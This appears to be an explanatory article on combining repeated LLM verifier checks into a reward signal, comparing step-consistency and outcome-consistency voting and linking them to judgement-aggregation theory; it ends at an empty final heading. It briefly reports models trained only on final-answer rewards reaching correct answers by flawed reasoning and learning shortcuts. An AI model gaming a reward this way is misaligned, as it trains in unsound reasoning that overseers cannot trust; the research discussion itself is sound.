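# Step consistency, outcome consistency and meta-critics: combining several verifier judgements into one reward signal

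## Why ask a verifier more than once, and what has to be combined?

A verifier is a language model that checks a solution written by another model. Developers use verifiers to filter training data, to pick the best of several candidate answers, and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and receives a number for each attempt. A verifier run twice on the same solution may pass it once and fail it once. The training algorithm needs a single number per attempt, so developers need a rule for combining conflicting checks into one judgement.

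Two of the rules, step consistency and outcome consistency, use majority votes. Step consistency takes a vote on each reasoning step, then keeps a check that matches the majority on every step. Outcome consistency takes a vote only on the final yes-or-no verdict. Both names come from *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated as SPARK. A pessimistic rule is harsher and rejects a solution, or flags a step, if any check finds an error. A unanimity rule is more lenient and flags a step only when every check flags it. Developers can also use a meta-critic, a model that reads a check and writes a meta-critique correcting it or rating its quality.

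### What a verifier produces

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give a small example. Tim cancels a cable package that costs 60 dollars a month and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs 10 dollars. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars each, with 20% off for taking both. How much does he save? A model answered 42 dollars. Here is its solution cut into steps, with the judgements a careful checker would give:

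| Step | Solution | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cable costs 60 | correct | The problem gives this figure |
| 2 | Netflix costs 10 | correct | The problem gives this figure |
| 3 | The bundle costs 10 × 80% = 8 | incorrect | Two services cost 20, and 20% off leaves 16 |
| 4 | Streaming costs 10 + 8 = 18 | incorrect | The 8 should be 16 |
| 5 | Tim saves 60 − 18 = 42 | incorrect | The saving is 60 − 26 = 34 |

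Each entry in the third column is a step judgement. The verdict, a yes or no on the whole solution, would go below the table, and here it is no. A verification is one complete sampled check, which consists of the step judgements, usually with reasons, and the verdict. Many papers call a verification a critique.

In one example, the solver overlooked the word "each". Zhang and colleagues had trained a verifier to write out its reasoning, and it found the mistake at step 3. A conventional model that returns only a score rated the same solution 0.999 out of 1.

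### Why two checks of the same solution differ

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible next token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

Suppose a model labelling a step gives "correct" a score of 2 and "incorrect" a score of 1, and these are the only possible tokens. The probability of "correct" is 73% at temperature T = 1 and 88% at T = 0.5, and it approaches 100% as T approaches 0. At any temperature above zero, the model therefore has some chance of choosing "incorrect". A written verification also samples many tokens before it reaches a label, and an early one can change the reasoning that follows.

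In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the model's own majority. The rate varied widely between questions. The median was 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 questions exceeded 20%. Some of this may reflect answer order as well as sampling noise, because Yagubyan also shuffled which answer came first and one of the models favoured the first position. Choosing between two good essays is also a different task from checking algebra. Still, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier repeat tests that also found instability at temperature 1, where judges repeated their verdict as little as 70% of the time, compared with more than 95% at temperature 0.

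Running the verifier at temperature 0 makes its judgement repeatable, but not necessarily correct. In the example above, every run would return the label "correct" and hide the 27% probability that the model gave to the alternative. Sampling several verifications reveals this kind of uncertainty. In a harder problem from Zhang and colleagues, a solver simplified (3/2)(x − 8) − 1 to 3x/2 − 23/2 instead of 3x/2 − 13. One sampled verification found this error, but the average probability of "yes" over 32 verifications was still 0.438, not far from an even split.

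Averaging more runs reduces random scatter, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the runs share. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, traced between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance to the sampling temperature, depending on the model. Temperature hardly changed how harshly each model graded.

### Why training needs a judge

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to a problem, each solution receives a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring solutions more likely. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, the main attraction is that nobody has to demonstrate a correct method, which is hard for many tasks whose finished answers are easy to check.

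The simplest version is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Researchers call the known answer the ground truth, and use the same term for human labels of which steps are right. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) credit rewards for correct final answers with taking models from poor results to near the maximum score on the AIME and HMMT mathematics contests within a year.

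They also explain that comparing final answers doesn't work for proofs, which have no final number, or for open problems, which have no known answer. Even when there is a known answer, a model can reach it by bad reasoning and still get the full reward.

Solutions often reach the correct final answer despite an error in the reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians read solutions from twelve open models and marked the first wrong step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing an error was 3.5% for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The models date from 2024, so current rates may well be lower, but the share rose with difficulty in every model tested. Training on outcomes can make the problem worse. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026)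 used chess as a test case, because an engine can check every intermediate claim, and found that models trained only on outcomes, without a structured reasoning format, learned shortcuts.

### Outcome and process reward models

A reward model is trained to produce the reward. An outcome reward model scores the whole solution and is usually trained on whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each reasoning step.

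Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argued for process models, which judge each step, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The OpenAI team paid people to label 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, then used the trained models to choose among candidate solutions to each problem. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process model chose a correct solution from 100 candidates 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model. The team scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a five-step solution with 95% confidence at every step scores 0.77. They did not use these scores for reinforcement learning.

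Labels on that scale are expensive, and much later work has looked for substitutes. One common method samples many continuations from a step and counts how many reach the known answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its step labels from Lean, a formal proof checker. Rahman and colleagues use only repeated verification by another model, without human labelers or known answers.

Reward models have also changed in form. Older, discriminative models output a number for each step. A generative model writes its judgement as text and can reason before giving it (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025, *Process Reward Models That Think*). Rahman and colleagues train two kinds of generative model. Their PRM writes only the labels and the verdict, while their PRM-CoT (for "chain of thought") also writes its reasons before each label.

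### How ProcessBench scores a judge

Most comparisons of step-checking models use the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from those marked solutions. It has 3,400 of them. At least three experts had to agree on the location of the first error, and the team discarded about 30% of cases for lack of agreement. The model under test must name the earliest wrong step or declare all steps correct. Steps after the first error do not count, because whether they are wrong can depend on convention, as with step 4 of Tim's problem, where 10 + 8 is indeed 18.

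A judge can fail by passing a flawed step or by rejecting a sound one. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls these under-critical and over-critical mistakes. ProcessBench measures accuracy separately on flawed solutions (a) and sound ones (b), and reports their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

On the grade-school problems, GPT-4o found the first error in 70.0% of flawed solutions and passed 91.2% of sound ones. Its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 70.0 × 91.2 / (70.0 + 91.2) = 79.2. The small model Qwen2.5-Math-7B passed every sound solution but found the first error in only 15.5% of flawed ones. Its F1 is 26.8, whereas a plain average would give 57.8. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a judge that approves nearly everything scores badly.

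The benchmark gives no credit to a judge that correctly rejects a solution but picks the wrong step as the error. This matters when comparing voting on steps with voting on verdicts, because a verdict doesn't show which step is wrong.

Zheng and colleagues also tested the open models using either a single deterministic answer or the most common of eight sampled answers. Voting raised QwQ-32B-Preview's average score over the four problem sets from 49.1 to 71.5 but lowered Llama-3-70B's from 36.7 to 29.1, so asking more often does not guarantee a better judgement.

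### Votes among solutions and votes among verifications

Voting was first applied to solutions. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. If five attempts at Tim's problem gave 34, 42, 34, 26 and 34, the method would return 34. No one needs to read the reasoning, but the method only works when answers can be compared, which is rarely possible with two proofs of a theorem.

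Voting among verifications means checking one solution several times and taking the majority verdict. Five checks of the 42-dollar attempt might give no, no, yes, no and yes, so the majority rejects it. Because every verdict is either yes or no, this works for a proof as well as for a sum. Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to generative verifiers in 2024. They averaged the probability of "yes" over the sampled verifications and called this majority voting, although the average keeps each check's degree of confidence. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averages the same way at each step and can then apply a cut-off of 0.5.

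The difference matters in training because a vote among solutions can also serve as a reward. The model gets a reward of 1 when it gives the same answer as most of its other attempts. When Rahman and colleagues tried this, training collapsed.

The meta-critic comes from a separate line of work. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write criticisms of summaries, and people given these criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The same models also learned to judge whether a criticism was valid and helpful. The researchers hoped that assessing a criticism would be easier than assessing the original answer, much as confirming a reported bug is easier than finding one.

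### Before training or during it

Developers can combine verifications at two points. One is before training, to make labels for a reward model. Rahman and colleagues took 8,000 problems with eight solutions each and ran a 32-billion-parameter verifier 16 times on every solution, for about a million verifications. They reduced each group of 16 to one verification and trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on the roughly 63,000 examples that remained after filtering. The smaller model then judges each new solution during reinforcement learning.

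The alternative is to run the verifier several times on every new solution during training and combine the results immediately. This takes more compute, but the model is trained against the combined judgement itself rather than a smaller model's imitation of it. Rahman and colleagues' reinforcement learning used 17,000 problems with 16 attempts each, or 272,000 solutions in one pass. Verifying each solution 16 times would take about 4.4 million verifications per pass.

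The distinction can be less clear when training runs in rounds. Shao and colleagues combine many analyses of each new proof into a label, retrain their verifier on those labels, and use its score as the reward for the model that writes the next proofs.

### What "outcome consistency" means

Outcome consistency means that the outcome of a verification, its verdict, agrees with the majority of verdicts. Checking this requires no known answer. The term is easy to confuse with similar ones that several papers use for filters that do rely on known answers or human labels. For example, *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) uses "outcome verification" to mean keeping every solution whose final answer matches the ground truth.

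| Work | What it keeps | What must match |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, outcome consistency | One verification, picked at random from those that qualify | The majority verdict of 16 verifications |
| *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, "outcome verification" | Solutions | The known final answer |
| Zhang and colleagues, filtered rationales | Verifications | Whether the solution is known to be right |
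| Khalifa and colleagues, filtered verifications | Verifications | Human labels on every step |
| Zhao and colleagues, "consensus filtering" | Solutions with their verifications | Step labels estimated from known answers |

Even when the correct verdict is known, matching it is weak evidence that a verifier checked the solution well. Zhang and colleagues found that verifications selected for matching the correct verdict were often still poor, since a guess between yes and no is right half the time. Outcome consistency has the same problem, because a verification can agree with the majority verdict and still blame the wrong step.

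## How do step consistency and outcome consistency work?

Step consistency and outcome consistency use the same N = 16 verifications of a solution. Rahman and colleagues prompt the verifier to mark each step "correct" or "incorrect", with no partial credit, and then to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The voting happens afterwards and only involves counting, so neither rule takes more compute than the other.

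### The two procedures

y(j) is the verdict of verification j, and v(i, j) is the label that verification j gives to step i. 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so summing it counts votes. "Argmax" means the option with the highest count.

Outcome consistency has two stages:

1. Find the majority verdict: y_maj = argmax over y in {Yes, No} of (sum over j of 1[y(j) = y]).
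2. Pick a verification at random from those with y(j) = y_maj, and keep the whole of it.

Step consistency has three:

1. For each step i, find the majority label: v_maj(i) = argmax over v in {correct, incorrect} of (sum over j of 1[v(i, j) = v]).
2. Put the majority labels in order to get one pattern for the whole solution.
3. Pick a verification at random from those that have exactly this pattern, and keep the whole of it.

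Take Tim's streaming problem again, where the solver went wrong at step 3 and arrived at 42 dollars. Suppose the 16 verifications came out like this:

| Number of verifications | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | No |
| 2 | correct | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect | No |
| 1 | correct | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | No |
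| 5 | correct | correct | correct | correct | correct | Yes |
| Majority | correct (16–0) | correct (15–1) | incorrect (9–7) | incorrect (11–5) | incorrect (11–5) | No (11–5) |

Outcome consistency draws the training example from the 11 verifications that reject the solution. Three of them put the first error at the wrong step, so there is a 27% chance that the example will too. Step consistency draws it from the eight verifications that match the majority on all five steps, and all eight put the first error at step 3.

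Both rules keep a complete verification because a vote produces only labels, and PRM-CoT also has to learn to write reasons. Combining reasons from different verifications could produce nonsense, since a later reason often depends on an earlier one. For example, in a compound interest problem in the verifier's prompt, the checker recalculates 1.0175 to the power of 20 at step 4 and uses the new value at step 5. A reward model that writes only labels could learn from the majority pattern directly, but Rahman and colleagues train all their reward models on the verifications they keep.

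Neither rule checks the verifier's reasons. Two verifications can both mark step 3 incorrect, one because the solver priced one service instead of two and the other because of a percentage error that the solver didn't make. Step consistency is equally likely to keep either. The training example also omits the size of the majority, so step 1's label, chosen by 16 votes to none, appears as certain as step 3's, chosen by nine to seven.

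Step consistency also ignores the verdicts, because its formula compares only the step labels. The verification it keeps has its own verdict, which usually follows from the labels but doesn't have to. Rahman and colleagues list a verdict that doesn't fit the step analysis among the common verifier errors in their meta-critic prompt.

### When the two votes contradict each other

In Tim's case both rules reject the solution. They can also reach opposite conclusions from the same verifications. Here is the smallest example, with two steps and three verifications:

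| Verification | Step 1 | Step 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | incorrect | No |
| B | incorrect | correct | No |
| C | correct | correct | Yes |
| Majority | correct (2–1) | correct (2–1) | No (2–1) |

Both steps pass the step votes, so step consistency keeps C, which approves the solution. The solution fails the verdict vote, so outcome consistency keeps A or B. A reward model trained on this example would learn to accept the solution under step consistency and to reject it under outcome consistency.

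The contradiction arises because a different majority passes each step. A and C pass step 1, B and C pass step 2, and only C passes both. This can happen more easily in long solutions. Suppose each verification flags each step independently 5% of the time. Every step then has about 95% support, but only 0.95^15, or 46%, of verifications of a 15-step solution flag nothing. The step votes will almost certainly pass the solution, while the verdict vote leans towards rejecting it. Which vote is more likely to be right depends on how the verifier makes its mistakes.

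Courts with several judges have the same difficulty. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) calls it the doctrinal paradox. In the standard example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach. Another finds that the conduct would have been a breach, but that there was no valid contract. The third finds both. Two of the three judges accept each element, yet two of the three find the defendant not liable. These are the votes in the table, with "contract" as step 1 and "breach" as step 2.

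List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem can affect any group of three or more that votes on logically connected questions, not just courts. They call it the discursive dilemma. A group can vote on the premises and deduce the conclusion (the premise-driven approach), or vote only on the conclusion (the conclusion-driven approach). Step consistency resembles the first approach and outcome consistency the second.

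### What the impossibility result states

It is natural to ask whether a cleverer counting rule could avoid the contradiction. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while meeting three modest conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts any combination of individual views, provided that each person's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same result.

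A set of judgements is rational here if it is complete (it contains each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never contains both) and deductively closed (it contains whatever follows from the propositions in it). The theorem is that no rule meeting the three conditions always gives the group a rational set of judgements, even when every member has one.

The two-step example contains most of the proof. The propositions are "step 1 is correct", "step 2 is correct" and "the solution is unsound", where a solution is sound exactly when all its steps are correct. Two of the three group members support each proposition. Anonymity and systematicity together require the group to treat equally supported propositions the same way, so it must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because two correct steps make a sound solution. If it accepts none, completeness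 forces it to accept "the solution is sound", which implies "step 1 is correct", a proposition it did not accept.

For larger odd groups, List and Pettit add members in pairs, one who accepts both steps and one who rejects both, so their votes cancel out. For even groups, they construct a tie between "sound" and "unsound", where equal treatment again means accepting both or neither. The argument doesn't depend on a simple majority, so a two-thirds threshold would fail as well.

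Both voting rules avoid the contradiction by giving up systematicity. Step consistency counts the step labels and ignores the vote on verdicts, while outcome consistency does the reverse. Keeping one complete verification also helps, because its labels and verdict come from the same reasoning and are normally consistent.

List and Pettit describe another way to avoid inconsistency, which is to require a very large majority and leave the remaining questions undecided. With k propositions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees that the accepted propositions are consistent. A 15-step solution with a verdict has k = 16, so with 16 verifications, all of them would have to support a proposition for it to be accepted. Any step without a unanimous judgement would go unlabelled.

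The parallel with courts is not exact. Liability follows strictly from the two findings, but the verifier is prompted to judge whether the answer is correct, and a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. A verification may therefore be coherent even if it flags a step and ends in "yes". The two votes can also diverge because they partly measure different things.

Kornhauser and Sager didn't think that either voting method was always better. They proposed that judges faced with the paradox hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more and whether the issues are independent. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) later separated preferences from judgements. Three friends choosing a restaurant can count their preferences and ignore the reasons, because each friend is the final authority on what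 he or she wants. A judgement, however, is right or wrong by a standard outside the person making it. Step labels are judgements in this sense, since the algebra is either right or wrong. Developers can therefore compare the two voting methods against expert labels, a test courts can rarely run.

### When no verification matches the majority

In the two-step example, one verification held the majority view on both steps. With three steps, there may be none:

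| Verification | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | incorrect | correct | correct | No |
| B | correct | incorrect | correct | No |
| C | correct | correct | incorrect | No |
| Majority | correct (2–1) | correct (2–1) | correct (2–1) | No (3–0) |

The step votes mark all three steps correct, although every verification rejects the solution. Step consistency requires a verification that also marks all three correct, and there is none, so the formula gives no result. Under outcome consistency, the verdict is unanimous, so the rule keeps A, B or C at random. This makes the location of the error in the training example arbitrary. If exactly one step is wrong, the kept verification has a one in three chance of identifying it.

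List and Pettit describe the same pattern of votes in a workplace. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, and each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different point, so all three vote against the sacrifice, even though a majority accepts each point.

A simple model gives an idea of how often step consistency would fail to find a match. Suppose each step label agrees with the majority label with probability a, independently of all the others. A verification of an n-step solution matches the full pattern with probability a^n, and misses it with probability 1 − a^n. All 16 miss with probability (1 − a^n)^16, so the chance that at least one matches is:

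P(match) = 1 − (1 − a^n)^16

For a = 0.8 and n = 15, a^n is 0.035 and the chance of a match is about 44%. It depends heavily on the length of the solution and on the level of agreement:

| Agreement with the majority on each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.8% | 84% | 44% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 97.5% |

Rahman and colleagues hand-labelled 75 of their problem–solution pairs, which had 788 steps, or about 10.5 each. At that length, with 80% agreement, the model predicts no match for about a fifth of pairs. That would be roughly 13,000 of the 64,000, but the team kept about 63,000.

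The team reports the same count of 63,000 pairs for every method, including the baseline that runs the verifier only once and has no majority to match. The loss of about 1,000 pairs is therefore not good evidence of missing matches, which would correspond to 87% agreement per step. The team attributes the loss to "filtering" without explaining what the filter removed. A plausible explanation is that most of the lost pairs had some other defect, such as output in the wrong format, and that step consistency either found a match almost every time or used a fallback that the paper does not describe.

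### Why real verifications match more often than the model predicts

The independence assumption is probably the weakest part of the calculation. An error at one step usually affects later steps, and the verifier's prompt encourages the model to mark those steps incorrect too. In the compound-interest example, step 4 contains a miscalculation. The example marks step 5 incorrect because that step uses the wrong value. It also marks step 6 incorrect, even though it describes that step's rounding procedure as correct.

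If verifications follow this convention, the verification that blames step 1 in the three-step example is now (incorrect, incorrect, incorrect). The one that blames step 2 is (correct, incorrect, incorrect), and the one that blames step 3 is (correct, correct, incorrect). The majority pattern is (correct, incorrect, incorrect), so step consistency matches the verification that blames step 2, and its verdict is the same as the unanimous one.

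*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves a more general result: the paradox disappears if the votes have a structure called unidimensional alignment. This means the voters can be ordered in a line so that, for every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. With an odd number of voters, the one in the middle then agrees with the majority on every proposition. Verifications that mark every step after the first error as incorrect can be ordered by where they place that error, with those that find no error last, so the middle verification always matches the majority pattern.

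Actual verifications probably fall between full independence and perfect alignment. The same prompt includes an instruction to check each step independently, and a later step that doesn't use the faulty value can be sound. In Tim's problem, a mistake about the price of cable at step 1 would not make the price of Netflix at step 2 wrong. But even partial alignment has a large effect. If 40% of verifications match the whole majority pattern, the chance that at least one of 16 matches it is 1 − 0.6^16, or 99.97%, however many steps there are. A match is also more likely on easy solutions, because many verifications will mark every step correct.

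Some researchers don't label the steps after the first error, much as ProcessBench ignores them. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes each solution by a single number, the position of its first wrong step. A solution with T steps and no error gets the number T + 1. Different voting methods can still give different results with these numbers. Suppose five verifications place the first error at steps 2, 2, 5, 6 and 7. Zheng and colleagues' vote would return step 2, the most common answer. If each verification instead marks its first error and every later step as incorrect, a vote on each step gives step 5, the middle value, because that is the first step that most of the verifications mark incorrect.

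### Ties and missing matches

Any of these 16-verification votes can tie 8–8, and Rahman and colleagues give no rule for breaking ties. If each verification independently gives the majority label 80% of the time, a single step ties in about 0.6% of cases, and about 8% of 15-step solutions have at least one tied step. If the verifier is equally likely to give either label, a vote ties about 20% of the time.

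When there is a tie, the label may depend on how the software finds a maximum. Many standard functions return the first of several equal options, and the formulas list "Yes" before "No" and "correct" before "incorrect". Code that uses such a function and keeps that order would resolve every tie in the solution's favour. Running 15 or 17 verifications would prevent ties, provided every run gives a usable label.

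Rahman and colleagues also don't say what happens when no verification matches the majority pattern. The simplest option is to discard the solution, but the reward model would then be trained on fewer long solutions, where checking is presumably hardest. If verifications agree with the majority 87% of the time at each step, independently of other steps, nearly every five-step solution has a match, compared with only 64% of 20-step solutions. Another option is to keep sampling until a match appears. For 15 steps and 80% agreement, that would take about 28 further verifications on average, more than the original 16.

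Research on judgement aggregation offers a fallback that needs less compute. *Binary Aggregation by Selection of the Most Representative Voters* (Endriss and Grandi, 2014) studies rules that find the voter who best represents the group and adopt all of that voter's answers. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes this as restricting the choice to sets of judgements that someone submitted. Here, such a rule could keep the verification that differs from the majority on the fewest steps. The result would always be a verification that a verifier produced, with its reasons intact. If any verification matched the majority on every step, the rule would choose it.

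The kept verification may still contain labels that the majority rejected. A verification that matches the majority on 14 of 15 steps might flag a step that most of the others passed, and that could be enough to change the verdict. The fallback also does not settle the three-step example in the table, where A, B and C each differ from the majority on one step. All three are equally representative, so the choice between them is again random.

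## When should voting make the judgement more accurate?

The classic argument for settling a question of fact by majority vote is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people, N, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Condorcet's jury theorem has two conditions. Each voter must be right with the same probability p, which must be above one half, and the voters' errors must be independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as N grows:

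P(majority right) = sum over k from (N + 1)/2 to N of C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k)

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. With p = 0.8, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 99.6% with 15. When p is below one half, voting makes the judgement less accurate. Fifteen voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority 21% of the time.

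Rahman and colleagues use 16 votes. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that an even number of votes is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it if a coin flip settles ties, so the examples below use 15.

### A sound solution with ten steps

A verifier can meet Condorcet's first condition when it judges steps but fail it when it judges whole solutions. For example, a verifier might label each step of an error-free ten-step solution correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other steps. If it answers "no" whenever it flags any step, it judges the whole solution correctly only about 11% of the time (0.8^10).

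A single verification passes this solution only if all ten of its labels are right, which happens with probability 0.8^10, or 11%. If 15 verifications vote on each step, the majority is right 99.6% of the time, so all ten steps pass with probability 0.9958^10, or 96%. If they vote on the whole solution instead, each vote is right only 11% of the time, and the majority passes the solution about once in 18,000 attempts.

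The two votes use the same 15 verifications. Most of these contain a false alarm, but the false alarms fall on different steps. Each one is therefore outvoted when the vote is taken step by step, whereas in the verdict vote every verification with a false alarm counts as a "no".

On a sound solution with n steps, then, a verdict is right with probability p^n, and voting on verdicts helps only if p^n is above one half. This sets a maximum length:

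n < ln 2 / (−ln p)

| Accuracy on each step | Longest sound solution for which verdict voting helps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 68 steps |

Voting on verdicts helps little when a single verification is right only slightly more than half the time. With three steps and 80% accuracy on each, one verification passes a sound solution 51% of the time. Voting on the verdicts of 15 verifications raises that to 54%, while voting on each step separately raises it to 99%.

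In *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025), a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model checked human-labelled solutions that averaged 7.7 steps. It judged 78.6% of the steps correctly, below the threshold of about 91% for solutions of that length. The formula probably exaggerates the problem, because a verifier's errors tend to cluster in difficult solutions, which leaves more of the others without a false alarm. On ProcessBench, which provides a more direct test, GPT-4o passed well over half of the sound grade-school solutions, so verdict voting should work for most of them.

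### A flawed solution

Suppose that step 6 of the ten is wrong and the rest are sound. A verification approves this solution only if it misses the error and raises no false alarm, which happens 2.7% of the time, so the verdict vote almost always rejects the solution. But many of the "no" verdicts rest on a false alarm at an earlier step. A verification puts the first error at step 6 only if it labels the first six steps correctly, which happens 26% of the time (0.8^6).

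| | One verification | Step vote of 15 | Verdict vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution: passes it | 11% | 96% | under 0.01% |
| Flawed solution: rejects it | 97% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Flawed solution: puts the first error at step 6 | 26% | 97% | 27% |

The last figure for the verdict vote is for the verification that outcome consistency keeps. Nearly all verifications reject, so choosing among the rejections barely improves on a single verification. A reward model trained on such examples would learn the right verdict but, about three times out of four, the wrong location for the error.

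The step-vote figures describe the majority labels, which step consistency can use only when some verification matches all of them.

### When the verdict does not depend on the steps

The p^n calculation assumes that one flagged step is enough for a "no". A verifier could instead judge the final answer separately, for instance by solving the problem another way. If that judgement is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of 15 such judgements is right 99.6% of the time, however long the solution is. Verdict voting would then be more accurate than step voting, which is right 96% of the time on ten sound steps.

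A vote on final answers alone can be very accurate and still approve a flawed argument. Some systems judge the reasoning and the final answer separately. In *PRISM* (2026), the verifier labels each step and then checks the final answer. The answer check sets the range of possible scores, and the share of correct steps only moves the score within that range. *PRIME* (2026) combines judgements of whether the final answer matches the known one and whether the reasoning is sound into a training reward, so that a lucky guess doesn't earn full reward.

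Rahman and colleagues treat the verdict as an implicit summary of the step labels written before it, so their method is closer to the p^n case, although the verdict can still be "yes" after a flagged step.

### When an early mistake affects later judgements

The example also assumes that a verifier's errors on different steps are independent. Suppose instead that after wrongly flagging one step, a verifier marks all later steps incorrect too, as the worked example in Rahman and colleagues' prompt does after a real error. If the chance of a first false alarm is 20% at each step, the share of verifications that mark a step correct falls from 80% at step 1 to 64% at step 2, 51% at step 3, 41% at step 4 and 11% at step 10.

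The step vote now rejects the sound solution, typically placing the error around step 3 or 4, where support falls below one half. A verification marks the last step correct only if it flagged nothing, so the vote on step 10 is the same as the verdict vote, and step voting no longer has any advantage. To preserve the advantage, the verifier would have to judge each step assuming the earlier results are right.

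Another kind of dependence is harmless. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) considers voters who are right about one premise exactly when they are right about the other. Such a voter is as accurate on the conclusion as on each premise. In the ten-step example, a verification would then label every step correctly 80% of the time and every step wrongly 20% of the time, and both votes would pass the sound solution 99.6% of the time. The two voting methods also agree when false alarms spread, but then they agree on the wrong answer. The result therefore depends on how often a whole verification of a sound solution is free of false alarms, not just on whether the verifier's step judgements are correlated.

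### What judgement-aggregation theory adds

Philosophers worked out the two-step version of this problem for committees. In *Democratic answers to complex questions*, Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006) asked whether a group is more likely to reach the truth by voting on the premises or on the conclusion, the choice at the centre of the discursive dilemma. Their shorter account, *Democracy and Argument*, uses the example of a university department deciding on tenure, which a candidate deserves only if both teaching and research are good enough. Each voter judges each point correctly with probability p, independently of the other point and of the other voters.

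Their answer depends on whether the reasons have to be right. If they do, voting on the premises is always at least as good. If a single majority is right about both teaching and research, then a majority is right about each. The reverse doesn't hold, because the majority that is right about teaching and the majority that is right about research can consist of different people. In a very large group, for any p between 0.5 and the square root of 0.5 (about 0.71), premise voting is almost certain to be right for the right reasons, and conclusion voting is almost certain not to be. The upper limit is the p^n threshold for n = 2.

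If only the decision matters, conclusion voting can win. It does so when the group is small, the voters are not very accurate and few candidates deserve tenure. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time on each point:

| Chance that a candidate is good enough on each point | Premise voting decides correctly | Conclusion voting decides correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 73% |
| 90% | 49% | 40% |

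With the weaker candidates, three quarters of applications deserve rejection, and a voter can correctly reject one even after misjudging both points. These lucky rejections help conclusion voting. According to List, premise voting is at least as likely as conclusion voting to reach the right decision when all the premises are true, and the reverse holds when any premise is false.

For verifiers, verdict voting therefore looks best on hard problems, where most attempts are flawed. That advantage has some value in a filter that only accepts or rejects attempts, but little value in producing training data for a process reward model, because a correct rejection based on the wrong step trains the model on a false label.

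Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, objected to how Bovens and Rabinowicz's comparison treated votes on complete sets of judgements. It counted such a vote as wrong whenever no set won more than half the votes. Hartmann and Sprenger let the most common set win instead. They proved that if p is above one half and errors are independent, premise voting is still the best way to get every premise right among all rules that favour neither answer. In their calculations, the most-common-set rule was often only marginally worse.

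A verifier version of that rule would keep a verification with the most common complete pattern of labels. Unlike step consistency, it would always find a match. But the loss of accuracy may be larger for long solutions. With ten steps and 80% accuracy on each step, the correct pattern is four times as likely as any particular pattern with one mistake, but it appears only 1.6 times on average among 15 verifications, so a wrong pattern could easily tie with it or beat it by chance. The theorem also doesn't show whether a rule that deliberately leans towards finding errors would be better for some purposes.

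### How many votes are 16 verifications worth?

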